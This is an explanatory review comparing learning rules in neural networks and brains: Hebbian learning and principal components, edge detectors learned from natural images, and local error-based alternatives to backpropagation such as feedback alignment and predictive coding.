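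So both learners keep the same information. Whether they share individual features depends on the number of hidden units. With one unit, the encoder's weights must point along the first principal component, as with Oja's rule, but can have any length. With two or more, the decoder can undo any reversible mixing of the components. For example, if *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the first two components, hidden units that compute 3*c*₁ + *c*₂ and *c*₁ − *c*₂ do as well as units that compute *c*₁ and *c*₂. Baldi and Hornik expected gradient descent to produce random-looking mixtures, and Sanger noted that the mixture may depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples. A linear probe could recover the same information from Sanger's network and the autoencoder, but the distances between stimuli could differ, and individual units might not match.

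A penalty on large weights removes some of this freedom. Multiplying a hidden unit's encoder weight by 10 and dividing its decoder weight by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged, but if both weights were 1, the sum of their squares rises from 2 to 100.01. Rotating the hidden units changes neither the reconstruction nor the sum of squares. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) proved that solutions at the minimum can differ only by rotations and reflections. All these solutions therefore have the same distances between hidden representations, which fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that weight decay made pairs of linear autoencoders agree on distances. The hidden units may still mix the components, but a standard matrix calculation can recover the components' directions from the decoder.

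The penalty also makes the encoder and decoder weights transposes of each other, a match that has to be assumed in Sanger's circuit. But it completely discards any component whose variation is too small relative to the penalty.

Individual hidden units match the principal components only if something distinguishes the units from one another. Bao and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, penalised each hidden unit by a different amount, so that the unit with the smallest penalty learns the component with the largest variance. Sanger's rule distinguishes the units by giving them an order. Such methods are exact for linear autoencoders, but *PCAE* (2026), a paper on a nonlinear version of the idea, notes that they do not carry over to nonlinear autoencoders.

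The two kinds of learner also acquire the components in a similar order. Refinetti and Goldt (2022), in *The dynamics of representation learning in shallow, non-linear autoencoders*, used gradient descent to train a network with three nonlinear hidden units on artificial data with three strong components. The error fell in steps, and each plateau matched the error of a reconstruction from one more principal component than the one before. They point out that Sanger's rule also learns components one after another. Both learn directions with more variance faster, such as (1, 1) in the two-pixel example.

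### When the largest variance is irrelevant

Suppose one of the unit's two inputs is the overall brightness of a photograph, with variance 9. The other detects tree trunks, and is 1 when the photograph shows a tree and −1 when it doesn't. Half the photographs show trees, so the trunk input has variance 1. Brightness is unrelated to whether a photograph shows a tree, so the covariance matrix is [[9, 0], [0, 1]].

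Oja's rule converges to the weights (1, 0) or (−1, 0). The unit's output then depends on brightness and not on the trunk input, so no classifier could use it to tell trees from lamp posts.

Supervised gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to the label, which is 1 for a tree and −1 otherwise. With a step size of 0.1 and half the squared error as the objective, the average step reduces the brightness weight by 90% and moves the trunk weight 10% of the way to 1. If the brightness and trunk weights start at (0.1, 0.1), they become (0.01, 0.19) after one step and about (0, 0.89) after twenty, and they converge to (0, 1).

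The two learners differ in both learning rule and objective, so the difference in the features they find can't be attributed to the rule alone. Two more learners separate the effects of rule and objective. One is a linear autoencoder with a single hidden unit, which learns by gradient descent but has no labels. The other is a plain Hebbian unit whose output the researcher holds at the correct label during training. The average change in each of its weights is η times the average product of the corresponding input and the label. That product is 0 for brightness and 1 for the trunk input.

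| | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian rule | Brightness | Trunk |
| Gradient descent | Brightness | Trunk |

In this example, the labels account for the whole difference. The agreement in the right-hand column depends on the two inputs being uncorrelated. The Hebbian unit with labels weights each input by its own covariance with the label, whereas gradient descent also corrects for correlations between inputs. Local rules that use errors can make that correction too, but they are not purely Hebbian.

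A larger hidden layer also reduces the disagreement. A second unit under Sanger's rule would learn the trunk input, because it is the only component left. But if fifty unrelated inputs each had a variance above 1, the trunk component would come fifty-first, and a layer of fifty units would not learn it.

Like the Hebbian rule, supervised gradient descent gives more weight to the feature that varies more when several features predict the label equally well. Suppose instead that brightness is always 3 for a tree and −3 otherwise, so that both inputs reveal the label perfectly. Any weights with 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 then give the right answer every time. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at (0.3, 0.1), which relies mainly on brightness and points along the first principal component.

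### What whitening changes

Researchers often whiten data before training, transforming the inputs so that they are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. In the original example, where brightness and trees are uncorrelated, this only requires dividing brightness by 3. The covariance matrix becomes [[1, 0], [0, 1]], so every direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, which is the case Oja's theorem excludes.

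After whitening, the average change under Oja's rule is η(1 − |*w*|²)*w*, which adjusts the length of the weights but not their direction. The Hebbian unit therefore no longer tends to learn brightness, but it doesn't tend to learn trunks either. If its weights start at (0.6, 0.8), they have no average tendency to move away, although individual photographs still shift them. Supervised gradient descent still ends at (0, 1).

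Multiplying the trunk input by 10 makes its variance 100, so Oja's rule picks it instead of brightness. Supervised gradient descent ends with a trunk weight of 0.1, which cancels the change in scale and leaves its output for every photograph the same as before. The units of measurement therefore affect what the Hebbian unit learns, but they affect only how fast supervised gradient descent reaches its answer.

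Scaling the inputs can also make two local rules learn different directions. *When does the leading eigenvector agree with cluster means* (Argherie, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared Oja's rule with SoftHebb, in which several units compete for each input and the winners move towards it. SoftHebb first scales every input vector to length 1. Argherie used two clusters of points, one above the origin and one below, and stretched both sideways. The results depended on the ratio of each cluster's sideways spread (one standard deviation) to the distance from the origin to its centre. Once this ratio slightly exceeded 1, Oja's rule stopped separating the clusters and switched to the sideways direction. SoftHebb still separated them reliably up to a ratio of about 1.35. Above roughly 1.66, theory predicts that SoftHebb also switches to the sideways direction,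 and in simulations it mostly did. The two rules then agreed again, but on a direction that doesn't distinguish the clusters.

### From Hebbian circuits to shared concepts

In *Hebbian Natural Abstractions*, Sam and Jan use this mathematics to argue that people share concepts because human brains learn in similar ways from a world that has its own structure.

Sam and Jan's second post derives what two simple circuits would learn. In the feedforward circuit, many neurons send signals to one, whose weights change in proportion to *yx* − ρ*w*. The decay rate ρ is constant, whereas in Oja's rule it depends on the output. When the average change is zero, *Cw* = ρ*w*, so *w* must be an eigenvector of the covariance matrix *C*. They conclude that the neuron extracts the first principal component.

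In the recurrent circuit, every neuron connects to every other. The weight between neurons *i* and *j* changes in proportion to *x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ − ρ*w*ᵢⱼ, so the weight matrix settles at *C*/ρ, where *C* is the covariance matrix. The circuit then amplifies signals that appear in many inputs at once and suppresses those that appear in only one, which are more likely to be noise.

Two brains in the same world receive inputs with similar covariances, so their neurons should find similar components, whatever their initial weights. This is the proposed link between circuits and shared concepts. Sam and Jan present the mathematics as standard textbook material and a first approximation.

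The feedforward derivation assumes that a steady state exists, but *Cw* = ρ*w* has a non-zero solution only if ρ exactly equals an eigenvalue of *C*. For the two pixels, the part of the weights along (1, 1) grows at a rate of 3 − ρ and the part along (1, −1) at a rate of 1 − ρ. If ρ is 2, the first part grows forever. If ρ is 4, both parts shrink to zero. If ρ is exactly 3, the weights settle at a length that depends on where they started. There is no reason to expect a real neuron to have exactly that decay rate.

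The conclusion about direction holds for any ρ. The part of the weights along (1, 1) grows relative to the other part at a rate of 2, so the weights point more and more nearly along the first principal component as long as they haven't decayed to zero. Oja's rule also stabilizes the size of the weights, because its decay rate is the average of *y*², which rises or falls with the weights until it equals 3. Sam and Jan do say that other rules give equivalent results, and Oja's is one of their examples.

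The recurrent circuit has a steady state for any positive ρ, but only if the connections barely affect the neurons' activity, as Sam and Jan assume. With ρ = 4, the weights for the two-pixel example are [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 0.5]]. If each neuron's activity is its outside input plus the weighted activity of both neurons, the circuit multiplies the shared pattern (1, 1) by 4 and the opposed pattern (1, −1) by only 1.33. This is the selective amplification they describe, but it moves the activities far from the ones used to calculate the weights. Under the rule, the stronger activity would strengthen the connections further, so the derivation is reliable only when the amplification is weak. In 1990, Leen analysed recurrent networks designed to find principal components and showed that, for some settings, other steady states or endless cycles exist alongside the intended solution.

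The second post promised another with evidence from neuroscience, but as of September 2025, Samuel Nellessen's newsletter, which carries both posts, listed no such sequel. The argument so far is about what a simple rule would do, not what neurons have been observed to learn.

### Is a principal component an abstraction?

An abstraction keeps the information that matters for predicting other things. A principal component, which instead keeps what is most useful for reconstructing the input itself, can coincide with an abstraction when many inputs share a cause.

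Suppose 100 pixels all show the same tree trunk under changing light. Each pixel's brightness is the light level plus independent noise, both with variance 1. The first principal component weights the pixels equally and has variance 101, while every other direction has variance 1. Averaging the pixels reduces the noise variance to 0.01, so the component gives a very good estimate of the light level, which also helps to predict the brightness of other parts of the trunk. Oja gave a similar example, in which the input is a fixed pattern plus noise and the unit learns to detect the pattern. In cases like these, a Hebbian unit finds something that deserves to be called an abstraction.

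But adding one faulty pixel that flickers at random with variance 200 would make that pixel the first principal component, although it predicts nothing else. Scaling each pixel separately to variance 1 fixes this and preserves the correlations, so the light level then has variance 50.5 and the faulty pixel 1. Full whitening would not work, because it also removes the correlations that reveal the shared cause. A Hebbian unit finds an abstraction only if the inputs are scaled so that shared variation exceeds private variation, and the learning rule doesn't set that scale.

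Olshausen's course handout *Linear Hebbian learning and PCA* describes two further limits. One is that principal components must be at right angles to one another, though the causes of the data need not be. Suppose one cause raises both pixels of a two-pixel image equally and another raises only the first. If the causes are independent with variance 1, the covariance matrix is [[2, 1], [1, 1]], and its first principal component points along (1, 0.62), between the causes' directions of (1, 1) and (1, 0).

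The other limit is that principal components depend only on correlations between pairs of inputs. Concepts like "tree" involve more complicated patterns, which no weighted sum of pixels could capture. For one thing, a linear unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a tree responds just as strongly, with the opposite sign, to the photograph's negative. Olshausen notes that a Hebbian unit with a nonlinear output can learn from higher-order patterns, but the form of the nonlinearity determines which ones.

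## Why do so many algorithms learn edge detectors from natural images?

In the classic case of convergence between learning rules, a wide range of nonlinear algorithms trained on photographs of natural scenes learn detectors for short edges at particular angles. Unlike a linear Hebbian unit, these algorithms can learn from more than the correlations between pairs of pixels.

### What an edge detector is and where it appears

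A unit connected directly to the pixels has one weight per pixel, so its weights form a small picture, called a filter. In an oriented edge detector, a strip of positive weights lies beside a strip of negative ones, and the weights fade to zero a short distance away. The unit responds strongly to a boundary between light and dark that runs along the strips, and weakly to uniform brightness or a boundary at right angles to them.

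The standard formula for such a filter is the Gabor function, a wave multiplied by a bell-shaped bump:

*w*(*x*, *y*) = *A* exp(−*x*²/2σₓ² − *y*²/2σᵧ²) cos(2π*fx* + φ).

*x* runs across the strips and *y* along them. The two σs set how far the bump extends, and *f* sets how closely the strips are packed. The centre of the filter falls on a strip if φ is 0 and on the boundary between two strips if φ is 90°.

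Simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area for vision, respond to patterns of roughly this shape. *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields* (Ringach, 2002) measured 70 of these cells in macaque monkeys and found that Gabor functions described their receptive fields well.

*Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) describes an algorithm that learns similar shapes. The algorithm, called sparse coding, represents each small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of learned patterns. It minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty that is lower when only a few patterns are active. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten outdoor scenes, and the vast majority became local and oriented. Principal components of natural images, by contrast,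 are waves that extend across the whole patch.

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, used a different objective. Their algorithm, independent component analysis (ICA), looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent of each other as possible. It learned 144 filters from four scenes of trees and leaves, and most of them were local edge detectors.

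Backpropagation produces edge detectors too. Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, compared ICA filters with the first-layer filters of AlexNet, a deep network trained to label photographs, and found that the two sets look alike.

### Why different rules select the same filter

Natural scenes contain many smooth areas and a few sharp boundaries. An edge detector therefore barely responds to most patches and responds very strongly to a few. Its outputs have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are much more common than in a bell curve. The usual measure of this is excess kurtosis, which for an output with mean 0 and variance 1 is the average fourth power minus 3, and is 0 for a bell curve. The outputs of Bell and Sejnowski's ICA filters had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components.

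On whitened data, a rule that looks for variance has nothing to choose between, but a rule that gives extra weight to rare, strong responses still does. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian Learning as a Unifying Principle in Receptive Field Formation*, used this to explain why so many algorithms agree. They wrote the weight change as

Δ*w* = η*x f*(*w*·*x*),

with the length of *w* held at 1. The function *f* combines two things, how the unit's activity depends on its input and how the weight change depends on that activity. On average, the rule climbs towards weights that maximise the average of *F*(*w*·*x*), where *F* is the integral of *f*.

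Suppose three directions in the whitened data all have variance 1 but differently shaped distributions. The table gives the average of *F* for three choices of *f*.

| Output across patches | *f* = *u* | *f* = *u*³ | *f* = *u* − 3 above 3, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 or −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Bell curve | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |
| 0 in 96% of patches, 5 or −5 equally often in the rest | 0.5 | 6.25 | 0.04 |

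The linear rule scores all three directions equally. The two nonlinear rules have very different formulas, but they rank the directions in the same order, with the heavy-tailed one first.

Brito and Gerstner showed that several well-known algorithms have this form. Sparse coding with a single unit reduces to Oja's rule with a nonlinear response. In ICA, the response is linear and the nonlinearity is in the weight change. The form also covers the Bienenstock-Cooper-Munro rule, in which connections strengthen only when the receiving unit's activity exceeds a sliding threshold, and an approximation to a model of spiking neurons based on cortical measurements. Some of the agreement between these algorithms is therefore less surprising than it looks, because they are variants of one rule.

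They then tried ten functions on whitened patches. Seven produced local, oriented filters. The linear function produced no structured filter, and two symmetric functions, which give the same value for *u* and −*u*, produced local but unoriented filters. Reversing the sign of any of the seven produced random-looking patterns, because the rule then selects for the lightest tails instead of the heaviest. Brito and Gerstner estimate that about half of all possible functions have the right sign.

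The learning rule therefore matters, but only to a limited extent. Given the statistics of natural images, a unit can learn roughly two things, an edge detector or something like noise, and the sign of the rule determines which. Researchers who want to model vision have good reason to keep the rules whose sign produces edge detectors.

### Five algorithms, three senses

Saxe, Bhand and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity* (2011). They trained five algorithms on the same whitened data and compared the filters with measurements from animals. The algorithms were ICA; sparse coding; a sparse autoencoder, trained by backpropagation; K-means, which sorts patches into clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a filter; and a restricted Boltzmann machine, which learns a probability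 model of the data.

The data covered vision, hearing and touch. No suitable touch data existed, so volunteers in blue gloves picked up objects dusted with white powder. They used different types of grip in the same proportions that zoologists had recorded in macaques. Photographs of the gloves showed where the objects had touched them in 1,248 grasps.

All five algorithms learned local filters from natural images over a broad range of settings. From sound they learned filters for particular frequencies at particular times, and from touch they learned filters confined to one finger, as in the corresponding area of monkey cortex. Principal components of the touch data typically covered several fingers.

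Saxe and colleagues also changed the data to imitate experiments that gave animals unusual sensory input. Kittens that wear goggles showing only one orientation develop unusually many neurons tuned to it. Rats exposed to a pulsed tone develop unusually many neurons tuned to its frequency. When surgeons joined two fingers of adult monkeys, some neurons came to respond to both. To imitate the surgery, the team fused two fingers of the gloves and recorded 782 more grasps. All five algorithms reproduced all three changes. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* (Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill, 2013) found similar agreement among three sparse coding models across six abnormal visual conditions.

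These altered-input tests are better evidence than the results on normal data. Changing the data changed the features in the same way under every algorithm, even though the algorithms had different objectives and learning rules.

But two features of the design favoured agreement. Saxe and colleagues chose algorithms already known to learn Gabor-like filters, all of which produce sparse representations. They also trained about 60,000 models and reported the settings that best matched the animal data, so all five algorithms were tuned to the same target. As a check, they chose the settings using one sense and tested them on the other two. The fits were slightly worse, but the models still matched the same phenomena well. Saxe and colleagues attribute the agreement to the algorithms' shared preference for sparsity, which is the more cautious conclusion and probably the right one.

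### Do labels lead to edges for the same reason?

Brito and Gerstner's argument covers rules that learn without labels, but AlexNet was trained with labels. Ricci and colleagues looked for a connection between the two cases by tracking the first layers of three deep networks during training on ImageNet. The excess kurtosis of the filters' outputs started close to zero, rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and then levelled off. AlexNet's filters took on their Gabor shape during this rise.

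The rise in kurtosis fits the idea that supervised training also picks out heavy-tailed directions, but it doesn't establish it. Edge detectors have heavy-tailed outputs on natural images however they arise, so kurtosis would have risen even if the network had learned them only because edges help identify objects.

In the same paper, Ricci and colleagues found that algorithms with the same objective can need very different amounts of data. They built artificial data with *d* inputs, in which the values deviate from a bell curve along only one direction. They proved that FastICA, the most popular ICA algorithm, needs on the order of *d*⁴ examples to find that direction in one large step. Stochastic gradient descent, which here updates the weights after each example, needs only slightly more than *d*³. For 100 inputs, ignoring constant factors, FastICA would need 100 million examples and stochastic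 gradient descent roughly a million. Given the same data, one algorithm could therefore find the feature while another with the same best solution misses it.

The gap may not matter much for learning edges from real photographs. FastICA made no progress with 2*d* patches but found a heavy-tailed direction with 2*d*², far fewer than the theory requires. Ricci and colleagues suggest that images deviate from bell curves strongly enough to compensate for the algorithm's inefficiency. This might not be true of fainter features.

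### Whitening, patch size and sparsity

Whitening matters most among the choices that researchers make before training. Brito and Gerstner repeated their simulations with Olshausen and Field's filter, which whitens images only approximately and leaves extra variance in the coarse detail. In small networks, the learned filters then spread over most of the patch and resembled principal components. With 1,000 competing units, some of the filters became local again. The choice of nonlinearity made a small difference (one version of sparse coding produced shorter filters, for example), less than whitening or the number of units did.

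Bell and Sejnowski's learned patterns at first looked different from Olshausen and Field's. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on the images Olshausen had prepared, the two sets of patterns were alike, so part of the apparent difference between the algorithms came from the data.

Whitening has some biological justification, since there is evidence that the visual pathway removes some correlations before signals reach the cortex, though Brito and Gerstner think it unlikely that it removes all of them. ICA also learned similar filters from unwhitened images, only more slowly. This is a weak test of whether the filters depend on whitening, because ICA does its own whitening when it makes its outputs independent, which includes making them uncorrelated.

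Patch size matters less. Edge detectors appear with patches ranging from 12 × 12 pixels in Bell and Sejnowski's study to 64 × 64 in Ricci and colleagues' study. In 16 × 16 patches, Brito and Gerstner found that the best filters were only three or four pixels wide and scored equally well anywhere except near the border, so the border doesn't explain why they are local. Patch size may still affect the mix of filters. Most of Bell and Sejnowski's filters were tuned to fine detail because, they explain, covering a patch takes more small filters than large ones.

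Olshausen and Field tried three different sparsity penalties and got similar results. Brito and Gerstner showed that a single unit can learn an edge detector with no competitors and no limit on how often it is active. The preference for heavy tails is enough to produce edge detectors, and competition spreads them over different positions and angles.

When Olshausen and Field trained their algorithm on artificial images composed of isolated pixels, of gratings or of Gabor patterns, it recovered the components they had used each time, which suggests that edges aren't built into it. Algorithms can also learn edge detectors without photographs or any other exposure to visible edges. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Retinal Waves Leads to V1 Complex Cells* (2014), an algorithm that looks for slowly changing outputs was trained on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that sweeps across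 the retina during development. It learned units whose preferred stimuli resemble Gabor patterns.

### The typical filter and the full range

The filters in different networks belong to the same family, but these studies mostly compared whole populations of filters, for example by their distributions of width and orientation. They did not show that each unit in one network has a counterpart in another.

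The filters also match the whole population of cortical cells less well than they match the typical cell. Ringach described each filter's shape by *f*σₓ and *f*σᵧ, which measure the size of the bump relative to the spacing of the strips. Filters with many strips have high values, and round blobs have values near zero. Compared with the macaque cells, filters from ICA and sparse coding had too many strips, and almost none were the blobs that are common in the monkey. All five algorithms in the comparison by Saxe and colleagues also missed the blobs, so algorithms can agree with each other without matching the brain.

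*A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* (Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese, 2011) came closer to the macaque data. Its network of spiking units used only local rules and learned blobs, Gabor-like filters and long edge detectors, covering the range of shapes measured in macaques. The comparison included only the 116 of 250 macaque cells for which the Gabor fit succeeded. The network also had 1,536 units for 256 pixels, and network size by itself changes the range of shapes, so the better match can't be credited to the learning rule alone.

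Even if learned filters matched the Gabor shapes of V1 receptive fields perfectly, they would miss much of what V1 neurons do. *Broadband visual stimuli improve neuronal representation and sensory perception* (2025) points out that individual V1 neurons respond to natural images in ways that their responses to gratings or Gabor patches do not predict.

### From edges to trees

There is less evidence for similar convergence beyond the first stage. Brito and Gerstner built a fixed model of V1 and trained a nonlinear Hebbian unit on its outputs, to imitate the next visual area, V2. The unit learned to respond to one orientation across neighbouring positions. This pattern scored higher than two alternatives under all five nonlinearities they checked, but they compared only these three patterns and designed the first layer by hand.

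Recordings from later visual areas suggest that edge-like features remain useful there. *Computations that sustain neural feature selectivity across processing stages* (2025) found that curved Gabor filters described neurons better than the alternative models did in every area it studied, including V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing. The study doesn't test whether different learning rules would produce these features.

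A concept like "tree" is much harder to learn than an edge. Bell and Sejnowski call edges the first level of invariance in images because linear filters alone can detect them. Recognising a tree also requires ignoring changes in its position, size, angle and lighting, and they expected this to need nonlinear methods that did not yet exist. Olshausen and Field left the complex responses of later visual areas as an open problem. These experiments also gave the algorithms little chance to learn what a tree is, because a 16 × 16 pixel patch of a 512 × 512 photograph will rarely contain a whole one.

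A heavy-tailed output is also not necessarily an abstraction. Suppose a faulty pixel flashes at random in one photograph in a thousand, equally often brighter or darker. Scaled to variance 1, its output has an excess kurtosis of 997, about a hundred times the average for Bell and Sejnowski's edge filters. The cubic rule would strongly favour this pixel, although the flash predicts nothing else in the picture. An edge does predict something about its surroundings, since a boundary in one patch often continues into the next, but the rule selects edge filters for their rare, strong responses, regardless of what the edges predict.

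## Do brain-inspired rules that use errors learn what backpropagation learns?

A unit connected to the pixels can become an edge detector without any information about errors, but the hidden units of a deeper network need some solution to the credit assignment problem. Several rules send these units error information without backpropagation's exact backward pass. If a rule's weight changes equal the gradient, it is equivalent to gradient descent and learns the same features from the same initial weights. Otherwise, its features may differ from those backpropagation learns.

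The rules are easy to compare on the toy chain used earlier to explain backpropagation, which has an input of 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.8, an output of 0.4 and a target of 1. Backpropagation computes errors of 0.6 at the output and 0.48 at the hidden unit. With a step size of 0.1, it increases the first weight by 0.048 and the second by 0.03.

### Feedback alignment

Lillicrap and colleagues avoided the weight transport problem by sending the error back through fixed random weights. Let *W*₀ be the weights into the hidden layer, *W* the weights from there to the output, *h* the hidden activities and *e* the output error. For a linear network, backpropagation gives the hidden layer the error *W*ᵀ*e*, where ᵀ means that the table of weights is transposed so that signals can run backwards through it. Feedback alignment uses a random table *B* instead:

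Δ*W*₀ = η*Bex*ᵀ and Δ*W* = η*eh*ᵀ.

The hidden layer moves in a useful direction as long as *Be* is, on average, within 90° of *W*ᵀ*e*. At the start of training the angle is about 90°, so the signal is nearly useless. The forward weights then adapt to *B*, which never changes, and this shrinks the angle.

The toy chain shows how this works when the feedback weight is −0.3. The hidden error is then −0.3 × 0.6 = −0.18, so the first weight falls when it should rise. Once the first weight is negative, the hidden activity is negative too. The second weight then also falls, because it changes by the error times the hidden activity. With very small steps, the weights end at about −1.12 and −0.89, and the output is 1. The second weight now has the same sign as the feedback weight, so the feedback has become useful. Backpropagation from the same start would end at about 0.91 and 1.10. Both chains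 give the right answer, but a stripe raises the hidden unit's activity in the chain trained by backpropagation and lowers it in the other.

Lillicrap and colleagues found that the angle shrank quickly in larger linear networks but never reached zero. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified an average of 2.1% of new images over 20 runs, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. They reported that the two methods developed similar feature detectors. When they randomly removed half the forward and half the feedback connections, feedback alignment's error rate was 2.4%.

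### Predictive coding

In a predictive coding network, each value node holds a unit's activity, and an error node holds the difference between that activity and the value predicted for it by the neighbouring layer. In the supervised version, training holds the input at the picture and the output at the target. The hidden activities *z* then settle wherever they make the total squared prediction error smallest, and only afterwards do the weights change. For a linear network,

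*F* = ½ Σ |*z*ₗ − *W*ₗ*z*ₗ₋₁|² and Δ*W*ₗ = η(*z*ₗ − *W*ₗ*z*ₗ₋₁)*z*ₗ₋₁ᵀ,

where *l* numbers the layers. The update is local because it multiplies the error at one end of a connection by the activity at the other.

In the toy chain, the input predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, but the hidden activity would have to be 1.25 for the output to reach its target. The hidden unit settles in between, at 0.79, with a prediction error of 0.29 at the hidden unit and 0.37 at the output. The hidden error is still 0.8 times the output error, as in backpropagation, but both errors are smaller than backpropagation's by a factor of 1.64.

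Whittington and Bogacz (2017), in *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, showed that a predictive coding network can approximate backpropagation with local Hebbian weight changes. The approximation is good when the hidden activities barely move from their original values. *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models* (2022) uses the limit of very small movement to unify predictive coding with the two contrastive rules described below.

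In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) showed that when the activities settle fully in a linear network, predictive coding performs gradient descent on the usual squared error divided by a factor that depends on the weights. With one hidden layer and one output, the factor is 1 plus the sum of the squared output weights, which gives the 1.64 in the toy chain. They proved that the factor approaches 1 if the weights are scaled so that a very wide network stays stable and still learns features. The relative difference between the predictive coding and backpropagation gradients then shrinks in proportion to depth divided by width.

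Their proof covers linear networks. They also found nearly perfect agreement between the gradients in nonlinear networks, including convolutional networks and transformers, as long as the network was much wider than deep and its activity had settled. The deepest models needed up to 100,000 settling steps, and no experiment ran for more than 100 training steps. So the rules give nearly the same next weight update under these conditions, but nobody has shown that large networks trained with each rule have the same features after a full training run. The divided error is zero exactly when the ordinary error is zero, so both rules have the same perfect solutions, but they could still reach different ones.

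Outside this limit, the movement of the activities may even be useful. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* describes it as a distinct learning principle, in which a network first finds activities that match the correct output and then changes its weights to reinforce them. In the paper's experiments, new learning interfered less with earlier learning than under backpropagation.

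"Predictive coding" also refers to a different procedure. In Leutenegger's image network, predictive coding trains only the convolutional layers, using predictions from the layers above, while backpropagation trains the readout. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) uses the same architecture, lets the activities settle for only ten steps and trains the classifier separately. Both studies compare predictive coding with backpropagation in the context of brain data. Any difference they find doesn't contradict the mathematical result, because that result concerns a different procedure.

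### Contrastive Hebbian learning and equilibrium propagation

Contrastive Hebbian learning compares two states of the same network. In the free state, the network produces its own output. In the clamped state, training holds the output at the target, and feedback carries the effect to the hidden units. Each connection changes by the product of the activities of the two units it joins in the clamped state, minus the same product in the free state. When the output is correct, the two states are identical and the connections don't change.

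Cao and colleagues use a simple version with one sweep of feedback of strength γ. The hidden activity is *h*_f = *W*₁*x* + γ*W*₂ᵀ*ŷ* in the free state and *h*_c = *W*₁*x* + γ*W*₂ᵀ*y* in the clamped state, where *ŷ* is the network's output and *y* the target. The updates are

Δ*W*₁ = (η/γ)(*h*_c − *h*_f)*x*ᵀ and Δ*W*₂ = η(*yh*_cᵀ − *ŷh*_fᵀ).

With γ = 1, the toy chain's hidden activity is 0.82 when free and 1.3 when clamped. The difference, 0.48, is exactly the hidden error from backpropagation, and this holds for any γ. But the second weight's change is proportional to 1 × 1.3 − 0.4 × 0.82 = 0.972, whereas the gradient gives 0.3. With γ = 0.01, it would be 0.307. This version therefore matches gradient descent throughout only when the feedback is extremely weak.

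| Rule | First weight | Second weight | When both match the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 0.048 | 0.030 | Always |
| Feedback alignment, feedback weight −0.3 | −0.018 | 0.030 | Feedback weights equal the forward ones |
| Predictive coding, fully settled | 0.029 | 0.029 | Hidden activities barely move |
| Contrastive Hebbian, γ = 1 | 0.048 | 0.097 | γ approaches zero |

In *Equilibrium Propagation*, Scellier and Bengio (2017) set out to solve further problems that arise in deeper networks with continuous feedback. The free and clamped phases can settle into unrelated states, and learning may then get worse. Xie and Seung's earlier proof that contrastive Hebbian learning equals backpropagation also needed infinitesimal feedback and step sizes that grow exponentially with a layer's distance from the output.

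Equilibrium propagation replaces the clamp with a gentle nudge. The network has an energy *E*, and its activities settle where *E* is lowest. In the second phase they settle again with β*C* added to the energy, where *C* is the output error and β is a small positive number. If *u*ᵢ and *u*ⱼ are the activities at the two ends of a connection, its weight changes by

Δ*W*ᵢⱼ = (η/β)(*u*ᵢ^β *u*ⱼ^β − *u*ᵢ⁰ *u*ⱼ⁰),

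where the superscripts mark the nudged and free states. Scellier and Bengio proved that this becomes exact gradient descent as β approaches zero, for any pattern of connections, provided each connection has the same strength in both directions. That condition brings back a form of the weight transport problem.

*Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) distinguishes errors caused by a finite nudge from those caused by unequal weights. *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles* (Litman, 2025) shows that in networks with random fluctuations, the update for a larger nudge is still an exact gradient, but of the difference in free energy between the two phases, so a large nudge changes the objective.

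Even when equilibrium propagation computes an exact gradient, that gradient is for a network with two-way connections. If the toy chain's hidden and output units excited each other with a weight of 0.8, they would settle at 1.39 and 1.11 instead of 0.5 and 0.4. A comparison with backpropagation in an ordinary feedforward network therefore varies the architecture as well as the learning rule.

### A two-dimensional space of rules

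Cao and colleagues placed several of these rules in a space with two axes and studied how each affects the hidden layer of their small linear network, which learns the properties of objects such as oaks and pines. One axis is the feedback strength γ. Gradient descent is at γ close to 0, contrastive Hebbian learning is at γ = 1, and a relative of predictive coding is at γ = −1, where feedback inhibits the hidden units. They call this relative quasi-predictive coding because it differs in detail from the usual model. The other axis is a Hebbian term added to the first layer's update. This term is Oja's rule when positive and weakens connections between active units when negative.

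Each object has its own input unit (a one-hot input), so the hidden layer can learn the hierarchy only from the output. Under gradient descent, the weights from the oak's input unit change by *W*₂ᵀ*e*, where *e* is the error in the oak's predicted properties. The pine shares many of the oak's properties, so its errors and weight changes are similar, and the two trees develop similar hidden representations.

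These inputs have no structure for Oja's rule to learn, because all eight are equally common and never occur together. They behave like the whitened data discussed earlier, where the rule adjusts the length of a unit's weight vector but, on average, not its direction. If the Hebbian term dominates, whether the network represents the oak and the pine similarly depends only on the starting weights.

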